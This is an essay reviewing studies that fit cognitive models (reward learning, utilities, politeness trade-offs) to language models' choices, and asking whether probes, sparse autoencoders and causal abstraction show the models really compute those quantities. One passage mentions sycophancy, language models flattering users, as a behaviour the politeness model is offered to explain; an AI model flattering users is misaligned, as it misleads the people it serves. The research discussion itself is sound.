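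Their paper contains claims of all three kinds. They first argue, as instrumentalists do, that a theory can be useful before anyone knows the mechanism. They also describe a pattern, stubbornness, which the data support in most settings. But they then write that the fit "revealed the underlying strategies", and they call the language models "parameter-locked", meaning they learn slowly and choose deterministically whatever the sampling settings. The data don't establish even a pattern of slow learning, let alone a computation that produces it.

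### Simulated players who behave differently

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a game against a computer. The player is an employee who can work or shirk, and the computer is an employer who can inspect or not. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects, and by shirking otherwise. The employer adapts to the employee's habits. Sixty-seven people played 150 rounds each, as did the language-model players in seven groups, most of which were made up of about 50 copies of one model.

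The researchers compared three learning models. In the simplest, the player learns the value of working from rewards, much as in the planet game. In the second, called fictitious play, the player learns the probability P that the employer will not inspect:

new P = P + eta × (outcome − P)

where the outcome is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 otherwise, and eta is a learning rate. The third, influence play, adds another correction, weighted by a parameter called kappa, for how the player's own last move will change what the employer expects. Sohail and colleagues treat this as a sign of mentalization, or reasoning about what others believe. They also included a baseline in which each player works with a fixed probability.

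The researchers then simulated new players from the best model for each group and compared them with the real ones. They had prompted some of the language models to predict the employer's move before choosing.

| Player | Best model | Rounds worked: real / simulated | Switches: real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 34% / 35% | 46% / 48% |
| DeepSeek | Reward learning | 1% / 66% | 0.4% / 7% |
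| GPT-4.1 | Reward learning | 5% / 59% | 4% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% / 32% | 53% / 43% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | Fictitious play | 40% / 34% | 39% / 40% |
| Gemini, predicting first | Influence play | 23% / 26% | 22% / 29% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Influence play | 47% / 44% | 70% / 69% |

Gemini with the ordinary prompt is missing because no learning model beat the baseline for it. For DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 with the ordinary prompt, reward learning came out best in the model comparison, but simulations from the fitted model matched their behavior badly. DeepSeek shirked in almost every round, while its simulated counterparts worked in two thirds of them.

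A model can predict real choices well and still behave differently in simulation, because the two tests give it different histories. In the comparison, it predicts each choice from the real choices so far. If DeepSeek has just shirked 80 times in a row, another shirk is easy to predict. In the simulation, the players build up their own history. Sooner or later one of them tries working, is rewarded, and works more often. The simulated DeepSeek players earned about 50% more than the real ones. The real choices therefore follow a pattern, but it is closer to "always shirk" than to learning from reward. The learning model improved on the baseline by about 144 bits, which is very little over some 7,500 choices.

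A computational realist would also have trouble taking a low fitted learning rate in this game literally, because the prompts listed only the last ten rounds. If a player keeps a running value with a learning rate of 0.05, rewards from more than ten updates ago still make up 60% of it. A language model that isn't given those rewards can't use them, except through any traces they left in its recent choices.

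Sohail and colleagues also tested whether eta and kappa track the behaviour they should. People with a higher kappa switched more and earned more, and people with a higher eta followed the employer's last move more closely. These relationships were weaker and only partly present in the language models. Fifty copies of GPT-4.1 with the same prompt differ from one another much less than fifty people do, and a parameter that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything. The researchers conclude that these results "remain interpretable only for human participants". This limit comes from the sample, and testing fifty different language models might remove it.

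The researchers describe their method as uncovering latent computations, although they admit that a mechanistic explanation is impossible because the models are closed. The pattern-realist claim looks reasonable for GPT-4.1 when it predicts the employer's move first, since the influence play model reproduced its rate of working, its switching and its earnings. No other group of language models passed all three checks. Gemini's results are a reason not to make a stronger claim. Influence play fitted Gemini best when it predicted first, yet Gemini's predictions of the employer's moves were right less often than chance.

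### Honesty and kindness

Researchers have also fitted models of choices that involve no learning. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model of politeness that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The speaker picks one of eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". Each reply has a total utility,

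U = w1 × informativeness + w2 × kindness + w3 × self-presentation

and the softmax rule turns the utilities into probabilities. Informativeness measures how well a listener could work out the real rating, and kindness is the rating the listener would infer on average. Self-presentation measures how well the reply makes the speaker seem honest or kind. A further parameter, phi, sets which impression the speaker is aiming for, from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative.

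Leaving out self-presentation, suppose that "terrible" scores −0.2 for informativeness and 1.2 for kindness, and "not amazing" scores −1.2 and 2.2. With a weight of 0.7 on informativeness and 0.3 on kindness, "terrible" has the higher total, 0.22 to −0.18. Swapping the weights gives "not amazing" the higher total, 1.18 to 0.78.

Murthy and colleagues fitted this model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When they told a system to be informative or to make the listener feel good, phi moved in the expected direction, and it moved more than it does in people. Systems that reason before answering had a phi about 0.2 higher than those that don't. But the comparison also involved different systems, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

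The researchers checked the fits by predicting replies they had left out of the fitting. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. The fitted weights therefore contain information about the replies, but random parameters are a weak baseline. A comparison with a simpler model, such as one in which the speaker cares only about kindness and informativeness, would have been a harder test.

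The data support an instrumentalist reading, and the orderly response to instructions is some evidence of a real pattern. Murthy and colleagues go further by offering the method as an account of the mechanisms behind behaviours such as sycophancy, or flattering users. But a system trained on human writing could choose polite replies without calculating what a listener would infer from them. Murthy and colleagues also acknowledge that the goals in a model built for people might not best describe a language model.

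### Utilities from stated preferences

The boldest realist claims concern utility functions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean, mu, with a variance, sigma²:

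P(x over y) = Φ[(mu(x) − mu(y)) / √(sigma²(x) + sigma²(y))]

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Circular preferences became rarer, making up less than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from curves fitted to GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, and recommend treating AI systems as "genuinely possessing their own goals and values". They also looked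 for the utilities in the models' internal activity, which is a different kind of evidence from the models' answers.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that one utility function is enough to predict a model's preferences. They had seven models with downloadable weights choose repeatedly between jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. If all choices come from one ranking plus the same kind of noise for every item, they must meet a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

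The choices broke this condition far more than chance would allow, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Mazeika and colleagues' model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, which slightly weakens this evidence against them. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. B then beats C almost every time, but A beats C only 63% of the time, which breaks the condition even though the outcomes have a single ranking. But unequal noise cannot produce a full circle of preferences like the one with the athlete. The two groups also tested different models on different questions,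 and larger models may be more consistent.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each choice a language model makes comes from one of several rankings. Their mixture model often predicted choices better than a single ranking did, and it needed between one and almost five rankings, depending on the language model and the task. They compare a language model to a parliament, but state in a footnote that they mean only that it behaves "as if" its choices came from such rankings. That caution is wise because the rankings need not be competing values. The mixture model needed almost five to describe how the small model OLMo 3 7B compared city populations, a question with a right answer. In tests on artificial data, the method also became less accurate when there were five rankings.

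The utility fits can predict choices well despite the statistical rejection. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fits on seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. An instrumentalist could reasonably ignore a few impossible triples for the sake of that accuracy.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether the utilities affect anything besides these choices. They had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. A direct appeal for effort raised the equivalent figure to 76.8%, so the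 models could produce work that the judges recognized as better.

A realist could reply that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or that developers train them to do good work whatever it is for. Either is possible, but both replies give up the idea that the fitted utilities are general motives. The models didn't ignore the sponsor altogether, since offers to fund harmful causes did make their writing worse. The data support a pattern in what the models choose when asked to choose, but not the claim that the same utilities drive the rest of their behaviour.

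### When the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they fitted stay similar when the questions are changed superficially. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This is good evidence for a pattern that doesn't depend on one prompt, at least in those two models.

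They handled the order of the options differently, asking each question in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always answered "A" would then appear indifferent between every pair of outcomes. This keeps such a bias from favouring any outcome, but it doesn't show that the choices are free of it. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which just reversing the answer options made language models less consistent. The bias is obvious in the planet game, where the models almost always started with X, which the instructions name first. When X was also the better planet, a preference for the first option would have looked like successful learning. Wang and colleagues leave varying the prompt to future work.

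Prompt changes that alter a language model's task can matter more than rephrasing. Telling DeepSeek to predict the employer's move changed the cognitive model that best fit its choices from reward learning to fictitious play. This is hardly surprising, because that prediction is the step fictitious play adds. But when Sohail and colleagues gave DeepSeek a similar prompt for rock-paper-scissors, the best-fitting model became simpler, changing from one that infers how deeply the opponent is reasoning to fictitious play. So neither strategy is characteristic of DeepSeek across games and prompts.

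Changing the sampling settings can affect a model's behaviour more than its fitted parameters. With equal odds, DeepSeek switched after 3% of its unrewarded visits under the strictest setting and about 15% at the highest temperature, yet its fitted beta stayed at the upper limit. Beta would have stayed there even if its best-fitting value without the limit had fallen from 50 to 15.

Because beta depends on the unit of reward, so does how restrictive its upper limit is. Wang and colleagues' reward totals count each payout as 1, and a limit of 5 would have been far less restrictive if they had counted it as 100 coins. Their experiment doesn't address the separate question of whether the language models would learn differently if the planets paid 1 coin or 10,000. Zhou and Ackerman did vary the stakes, and found that the writing didn't improve when the differences in fitted utility were larger.

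### The case for fits as tools

An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of these criticisms. Someone choosing a chatbot to advise customers wants to know whether it will keep recommending its first pick after bad results, and a fitted model can help predict this without a theory of what happens inside the chatbot. Fitting also puts very different systems on a common scale. Murthy and colleagues fitted their model to two small language models throughout training and found that the fitted weights changed most in the first quarter. The starting model seemed to matter more than which human or artificial feedback dataset was used to train it. A developer could use these findings even if neither language model computes a utility.

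Language models also suit this approach better than people do. In an afternoon, an engineer can have a chatbot play 200 fresh games under each of eight conditions, which a psychologist couldn't ask of a student. If the parameters change with the prompt, the engineer can refit them using the prompt that customers will see. Even a cap on beta is acceptable if the forecasts are good enough for the purpose.

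This defence works only if the fitted model forecasts better than something simpler. For DeepSeek in the inspection game, simply predicting that it will shirk forecasts a whole session better than the winning learning model does. The defence also covers only settings similar to the one the data came from, and similarity is hard to judge in advance. Utilities that predicted 94% of choices about which outcome to fund did not predict the quality of essays written to get an outcome funded, although the two tasks seem closely related.

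## What tests beyond fit show about transformers

Anyone with a language model's weights can read and change every number the model computes while it plays a game. Researchers can therefore look inside the model for a value or a prediction error, as neuroscientists have done with dopamine neurons, and repeat the experiment as often as they like.

Being able to decode a quantity from a transformer's activity is weak evidence for computational realism. The evidence is stronger if changing that activity changes the transformer's behaviour, and stronger still if the behaviour changes in the way the learning model's equations predict.

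### Decoding, changing and predicting

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds its own results, so the list carries information from all the earlier layers. In Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, the list contains 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers.

Researchers can train a probe to estimate a quantity from these numbers. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If a probe can estimate the value of Planet X in games it wasn't trained on, the residual stream contains enough information to work out that value.

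But the transformer may never have computed Q. The unrolled learning rule makes Q a weighted sum of past rewards, and a linear probe computes weighted sums. Suppose the residual stream holds the last ten results from Planet X as ten separate numbers. A probe can weight them by 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on, and get within 0.03 of Q, although only the probe has calculated it. A probe could recover a prediction error in the same way.

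Researchers can test whether the model uses some piece of information by erasing it and checking whether the model's behavior changes. As a control, they also need to erase comparable parts that should not matter, because damage to almost any active part of a network might lower performance.

The learning model's equations make more specific predictions. Suppose two machines are both worth 0.5, alpha is 0.3 and beta is 5, and the participant has just won on machine A. The prediction error is 0.5. If researchers could set it to some other number, the next choice should change as follows:

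| Prediction error | New value of A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.35 | 32% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 (unaltered) | 0.65 | 68% |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 82% |

The value of the other machine should stay the same. Accidental damage is unlikely to produce this pattern.

The equations also predict how long a change should last. If researchers raise the stored value of A by 0.1, the increase should shrink to 0.07 after the next result from A and to 0.049 after the second. A transformer that recalculates the value from the list of visits each time would show no lasting effect, because the list hasn't changed. This test could distinguish the player with a running value from the player with a notebook, which no record of ordinary choices can do.

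In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt similar conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. If someone lowers the state for machine A to 0.35 after a win, and the participant then avoids A, the state has misrepresented how well A has been paying.

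### Prediction errors in Llama

The leading evidence for a realist reading of a language model comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024). They gave Llama 3 70B three tasks, looked for signs of temporal difference learning in its residual stream, and then interfered with what they found.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right and arrived at an apple or an orange, neither of which earned points. It then chose left or right again and received some points. It played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds so that it would see varied outcomes. Llama often found the best route, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters did roughly as well as chance.

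Having two steps helps separate temporal difference learning from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Suppose the orange leads to 6 points, but the learner currently values going there at only 2. Arriving at the orange gives no points. The Rescorla-Wagner rule considers only immediate rewards, so it predicts no points on arrival and its prediction error is zero. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the temporal difference error is 0 + 6 − 2, or 4, because the orange is better than expected.

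Demircan and colleagues first compared models of Llama's choices. Temporal difference learning had a negative log likelihood of 2,729, against 2,864 for the Rescorla-Wagner rule. That difference is about 195 bits, or 0.04 bits for each of the roughly 4,600 choices Llama made itself. A model that only repeated earlier choices scored 5,745, worse than random guessing. But any softmax model can match random guessing by setting beta to zero, so this was probably not the best score a repetition model could get. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the learning model in future work.

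They then looked for a prediction error inside the model. Networks often spread one concept over many numbers and use each number for several concepts, so checking the 8,192 numbers one at a time might have missed it. They instead trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, a small network that converts the residual stream into a set of features and then rebuilds the original numbers from them. Its training penalises it for having many features active at once, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable.

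One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error. It jumped when the researchers changed the payoffs or the routes halfway through a game, as a prediction error should. But that correlation means the two share only about a third of their variation, and this feature was the best match from a search through all 80 layers. Neuroscientists who searched for value neurons in a similar way found them even in animals that weren't making choices, so the interventions are more important than the correlation.

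| Task | Correlation with the error | Features switched off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route to points | 0.58 | One, in layer 34 | Fewer points, and choices less like temporal difference learning |
| Predicting a learner's moves on a grid | At least 0.75 | Four, in layer 40 or later | Worse predictions |
| Predicting the next word in a random walk | 0.60 | One, in layer 64 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

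In the route task, the researchers also switched off the feature in layer 34 that correlated least with the error. This didn't make Llama's choices less like temporal difference learning. In the grid task, similar control lesions barely affected its predictions. These controls are useful because every lesion replaced Llama's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, and the copying alone evidently did little harm. But a feature unrelated to the error may also be seldom active. Switching off a feature that was as active as the error feature but tracked something else, such as the size of the last reward, would have been a harder test.

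The researchers also set the layer-34 feature to −10. Features in later layers then matched both the values and the errors less closely. This is roughly what the learning rule requires, because a corrupted error should corrupt the value that depends on it.

In the grid task, fifty simulated agents used temporal difference learning to search for a goal in a five-by-five grid. Llama predicted each agent's next move from a record of its earlier moves and rewards. It predicted better from the true rewards than from random ones, so it was using the rewards and not just memorising the route. But its features might represent the agent's prediction errors, which would help it predict the agent's moves, without Llama learning from errors of its own.

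The last task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of words, such as "cake, horse, gift", generated by a random walk among 15 words in three clusters. Each word had four equally likely successors, so nobody could predict the next one more than 25% of the time. Temporal difference learning can still learn the successor representation, which records how often each word is likely to come up in the near future. Llama's features correlated more strongly with this representation (0.62) than with a table of which word directly follows which (0.49). They also correlated much more strongly with the temporal difference error (0.60) than with a simple measure of surprise (0.18).

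Transition counts alone are enough to calculate the successor representation, so its presence does not prove that Llama learned it from errors. The lesion reduced Llama's accuracy and distorted the clusters in the next layer. But features matching the error soon reappeared in later layers, so Llama may have had the information elsewhere or recomputed it.

### Does Llama have a learning rate?

None of this shows that a learning rate fitted to Llama's choices corresponds to anything inside it. Demircan and colleagues set the learning rate themselves, at 0.1 in the first two tasks and 0.05 in the third, then looked for features that correlated with the resulting errors. A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it can't show what fraction of an error Llama adds to a value.

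Their comparison model also differs from the rule that keeps a single running value. In the route task, it averaged the error over the last four transitions, a window they chose because it fitted Llama's behaviour and activity well. In the other tasks, it averaged over the whole history. They justify this by saying that a transformer can easily combine many past episodes. That is reasonable, but it makes alpha harder to interpret. To measure alpha inside Llama, they would have needed to alter the error by known amounts and record how much the value changed. Switching a feature off shows that Llama depends on it, but not that the dependence has the size the equations predict.

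A transformer could learn from prediction errors without having a learning rate of the kind that researchers fit. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a proof that, with suitable weights, each layer of a transformer can do one round of temporal difference learning on everything in the prompt. For example, such a transformer might be given ten results from Planet X, six of them wins of 1 point, and start with a value of 0. Each layer adds up all ten prediction errors and adds a twentieth of the total to the value. The first layer raises the value to 0.3. The errors now add up to 3, so the second layer raises it to 0.45. The third raises it to 0.525, as the value approaches the plain average of 0.6.

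The order of the results makes no difference to this transformer, so old results never lose influence. Its step size is one twentieth, but that number is unrelated to how quickly old results lose influence, which is what a fitted alpha measures. The proof shows only that such weights exist, not that any language model has them. But it means a researcher could be right about prediction errors in Llama and still be wrong to call a fitted alpha its learning rate.

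Demircan and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They trained a separate set of autoencoders for each task, so they haven't shown that the same feature serves as a prediction error across tasks. They don't know how Llama computes the features they found, and they recommend repeating the work with other language models. I think their result is good evidence that Llama uses something resembling a temporal difference error in these tasks. But the resemblance is loose, and other procedures might produce similar features.

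### Notes in the margin

In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan found that a transformer solved reward-learning problems by another method. They trained the three-layer network on many small mazes, giving it a record of an explorer's moves and the best action from some position. They then tested it on new mazes without changing its weights. In a grid, it performed almost perfectly once its record included a single reward. It also took shortcuts in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random movement.

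Success at such tasks has two standard explanations. A model-free learner gives each position or action a value and prefers those with higher values, as in temporal difference learning. A model-based learner uses a map to plan a route. Fang and Rajan looked for both kinds of learning.

A linear probe could accurately read the value of a grid square from the network's activity, which could be mistaken for evidence of model-free learning. The probe was more accurate for values based on straight-line distance to the goal than for values based on the moves available. The activity seemed to encode where things were, and a square's position largely determines its value. In mazes shaped like branching trees, the probe could read values only within two or three steps of the reward, so those values could not have guided the network through the whole maze.

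A planner has to consult the steps between its position and the goal. But the network could still choose the correct move when the researchers blocked it from attending to its memories of those steps.

In the grid, the network appeared to compute its coordinates and the angle to the goal, then move in that direction. In the trees, it used the fact that the best move is nearly always back towards the entrance. Branching left or right was best in only 6 of the 127 positions, all on the route from the entrance to the goal. As it processed the explorer's record, the network marked the remembered moves on this route. It could then look up its current position, take the indicated branch if there was a mark, and otherwise head back.

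To test this account, Fang and Rajan restricted the last layer to memories of the current position. This did not affect the network's choices. When they allowed the layer only memories of that position that were not on the route, the network's choices got worse.

This network is like a player who records her results in a notebook, along with the conclusions she draws as she goes. When she has to choose, she reads a few of those conclusions instead of rereading all her results. Because the conclusions stay in the notebook, changing one could affect several later choices, so a lasting effect alone would not show that a transformer keeps a running value. The effect would also have to fade at the rate the learning rule predicts.

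Fang and Rajan trained their network specifically to choose the best move in mazes, so we may learn little from it about how Llama plays. But their study is a reason to interpret Llama's features cautiously, because a quantity from a standard learning model can be easy to decode from a network that chooses in some other way.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also predict its data almost perfectly without using the laws that produced them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting stars according to Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

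They then gave the network a little more training on a related task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. Someone who understood the orbits in Newton's terms would need few examples, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. The network's force predictions were poor even for our own solar system. When the researchers searched for a formula that summarised its predictions for other systems, they found a different one for each of five samples. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m)), where m is one of the masses, so it did not depend on distance.

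They call this method an inductive bias probe because it examines how a network generalises from a few examples, rather than what someone can decode from its activity. They also used it on networks trained to play the board game Othello, whose top choice was a legal move about 90% of the time. When the researchers then trained one of these networks to draw the board, it often got the pieces wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. Its picture of the board was good enough for its original task.

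The failure with gravity might have had a simpler cause. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned this imperfectly. They trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, added noise to make them more stable, and varied how many past positions each received. They then used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit.

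| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The transformer given only two positions seems to have calculated forces, as Newton would have. The one given 100 made better predictions, but it seems to have fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler would have. Anyone who judged the two by fit alone would therefore have preferred the one further from the mechanism.

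Liu and colleagues used no interventions, so their evidence comes only from decoding. Their weaker scores show why that matters, because a probe could recover the force fairly well even from a network that was probably fitting ellipses. A probe might likewise recover a prediction error from a language model that looks back over its list of visits.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

So far I have relied on an informal idea of what it means for a network to carry out a computation. The theory of causal abstraction makes it exact. Geiger and colleagues describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which some variables determine others and one can set any variable by hand. The network implements the algorithm if there is a suitable translation between them such that

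translation of (the network after change i) = the algorithm after the matching change

This has to hold both when the network runs undisturbed and under every change on an agreed list. A player who keeps a running value and one who computes a weighted sum make the same choices when left alone, but only the first computes a prediction error that someone could change.

Researchers usually test the condition by swapping activity between two runs. Suppose machine A is worth 0.65 in one game and 0.455 in another, while machine B is worth 0.5 in both and beta is 5. Researchers copy the activity that supposedly holds A's value from the second game into the first. According to the algorithm, the probability of choosing A should then fall from 68% to 44%. After many swaps, they report interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

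Agreement under all these changes still does not determine where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter version of the theory therefore assigns each variable in the algorithm a separate part of the network.

That part need not be a set of neurons. Geiger and other collaborators had earlier trained a small network to tell whether two pairs of objects were either both matching or both mismatched. They suspected that it checked each pair and then compared the two answers. No groups of neurons corresponded to those answers, but the researchers found the answers after rotating the coordinates used to describe the network's activity, much as one can describe a place by how far northeast and northwest it is instead of how far north and east. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation in small steps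 that bring the network's output after a swap closer to the algorithm's. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that the search adjusts only this mapping between the network and the algorithm and changes neither of them.

### When every algorithm fits

A rotation is a simple kind of translation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any translation, they can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network is large enough for the algorithm, that it performs the task, and that every layer retains enough information to identify the input.

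The last assumption suggests why the theorem holds. If the activity identifies the input, the translation can calculate what the algorithm would have computed from that input. It can then produce whatever new activity will make the network give the right answer. The algorithm's computation is attributed to the network but happens in the translation, as with a probe that calculates a value from a list of rewards.

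This also happened in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the language model should continue with "Juana". They compared several small language models with an algorithm that picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, they reached an interchange accuracy of 100% even on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. With linear translations, such as rotations, interchange accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

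Sutter and colleagues conclude that we learn little from causal abstraction unless we assume something about how networks store information. Researchers who allow only linear translations may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow more complicated translations, they may find variables that aren't there.

Geiger and colleagues reply that the theorem does not make computational explanations worthless. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a complicated translation, because the translation lets someone control the network, but they think some such claims explain little. We usually want an explanation to tell us what a system will do in new cases. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the proposed method should also manage pairs of arrows. A translation that doesn't match how the system works is unlikely to yield correct predictions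 about new cases.

Evidence from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their flexible translation had low accuracy on sentences with names it hadn't seen before. They agree that generalisation should play a central part, though they note that their theorem guarantees nothing about it. The reply does weaken the definition, because whether a network implements an algorithm in any interesting sense now depends on which new cases we care about.

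Someone looking for a prediction error in a language model should settle on the translation using some games, then test it on others with different wording, rewards and odds. They should also try it on a network with random weights. The Llama study is not very vulnerable to the theorem, since it altered single features and did not search for a complicated translation. Its weakness is that it never tested whether the changes were the same size as the algorithm's.

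### Many explanations of one network

Even simple translations may leave several explanations possible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on the logical function XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for each of the two combinations that give 1.

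The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. They also looked for places where the network might implement either of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

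The problem got worse in slightly larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues caution that either result from their toy networks may not carry over to large ones.

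They discuss several responses. A pragmatist can accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, and need not ask which is true. This is close to instrumentalism, but about the network's internals instead of its choices. Someone who wants a single explanation can demand more of it, such as an account of what the rest of the network does and why it is safe to ignore. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation.

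A computational realist can also reply that some disagreements don't matter. If every circuit that passed the tests computed a prediction error, we could be confident that the network computes one, even without knowing which circuit it uses. But if one successful explanation includes a prediction error and another doesn't, researchers would have to find a change to the network for which the two explanations predict different results.

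They can do this without understanding the rest of the network. This helps because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, as Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*.
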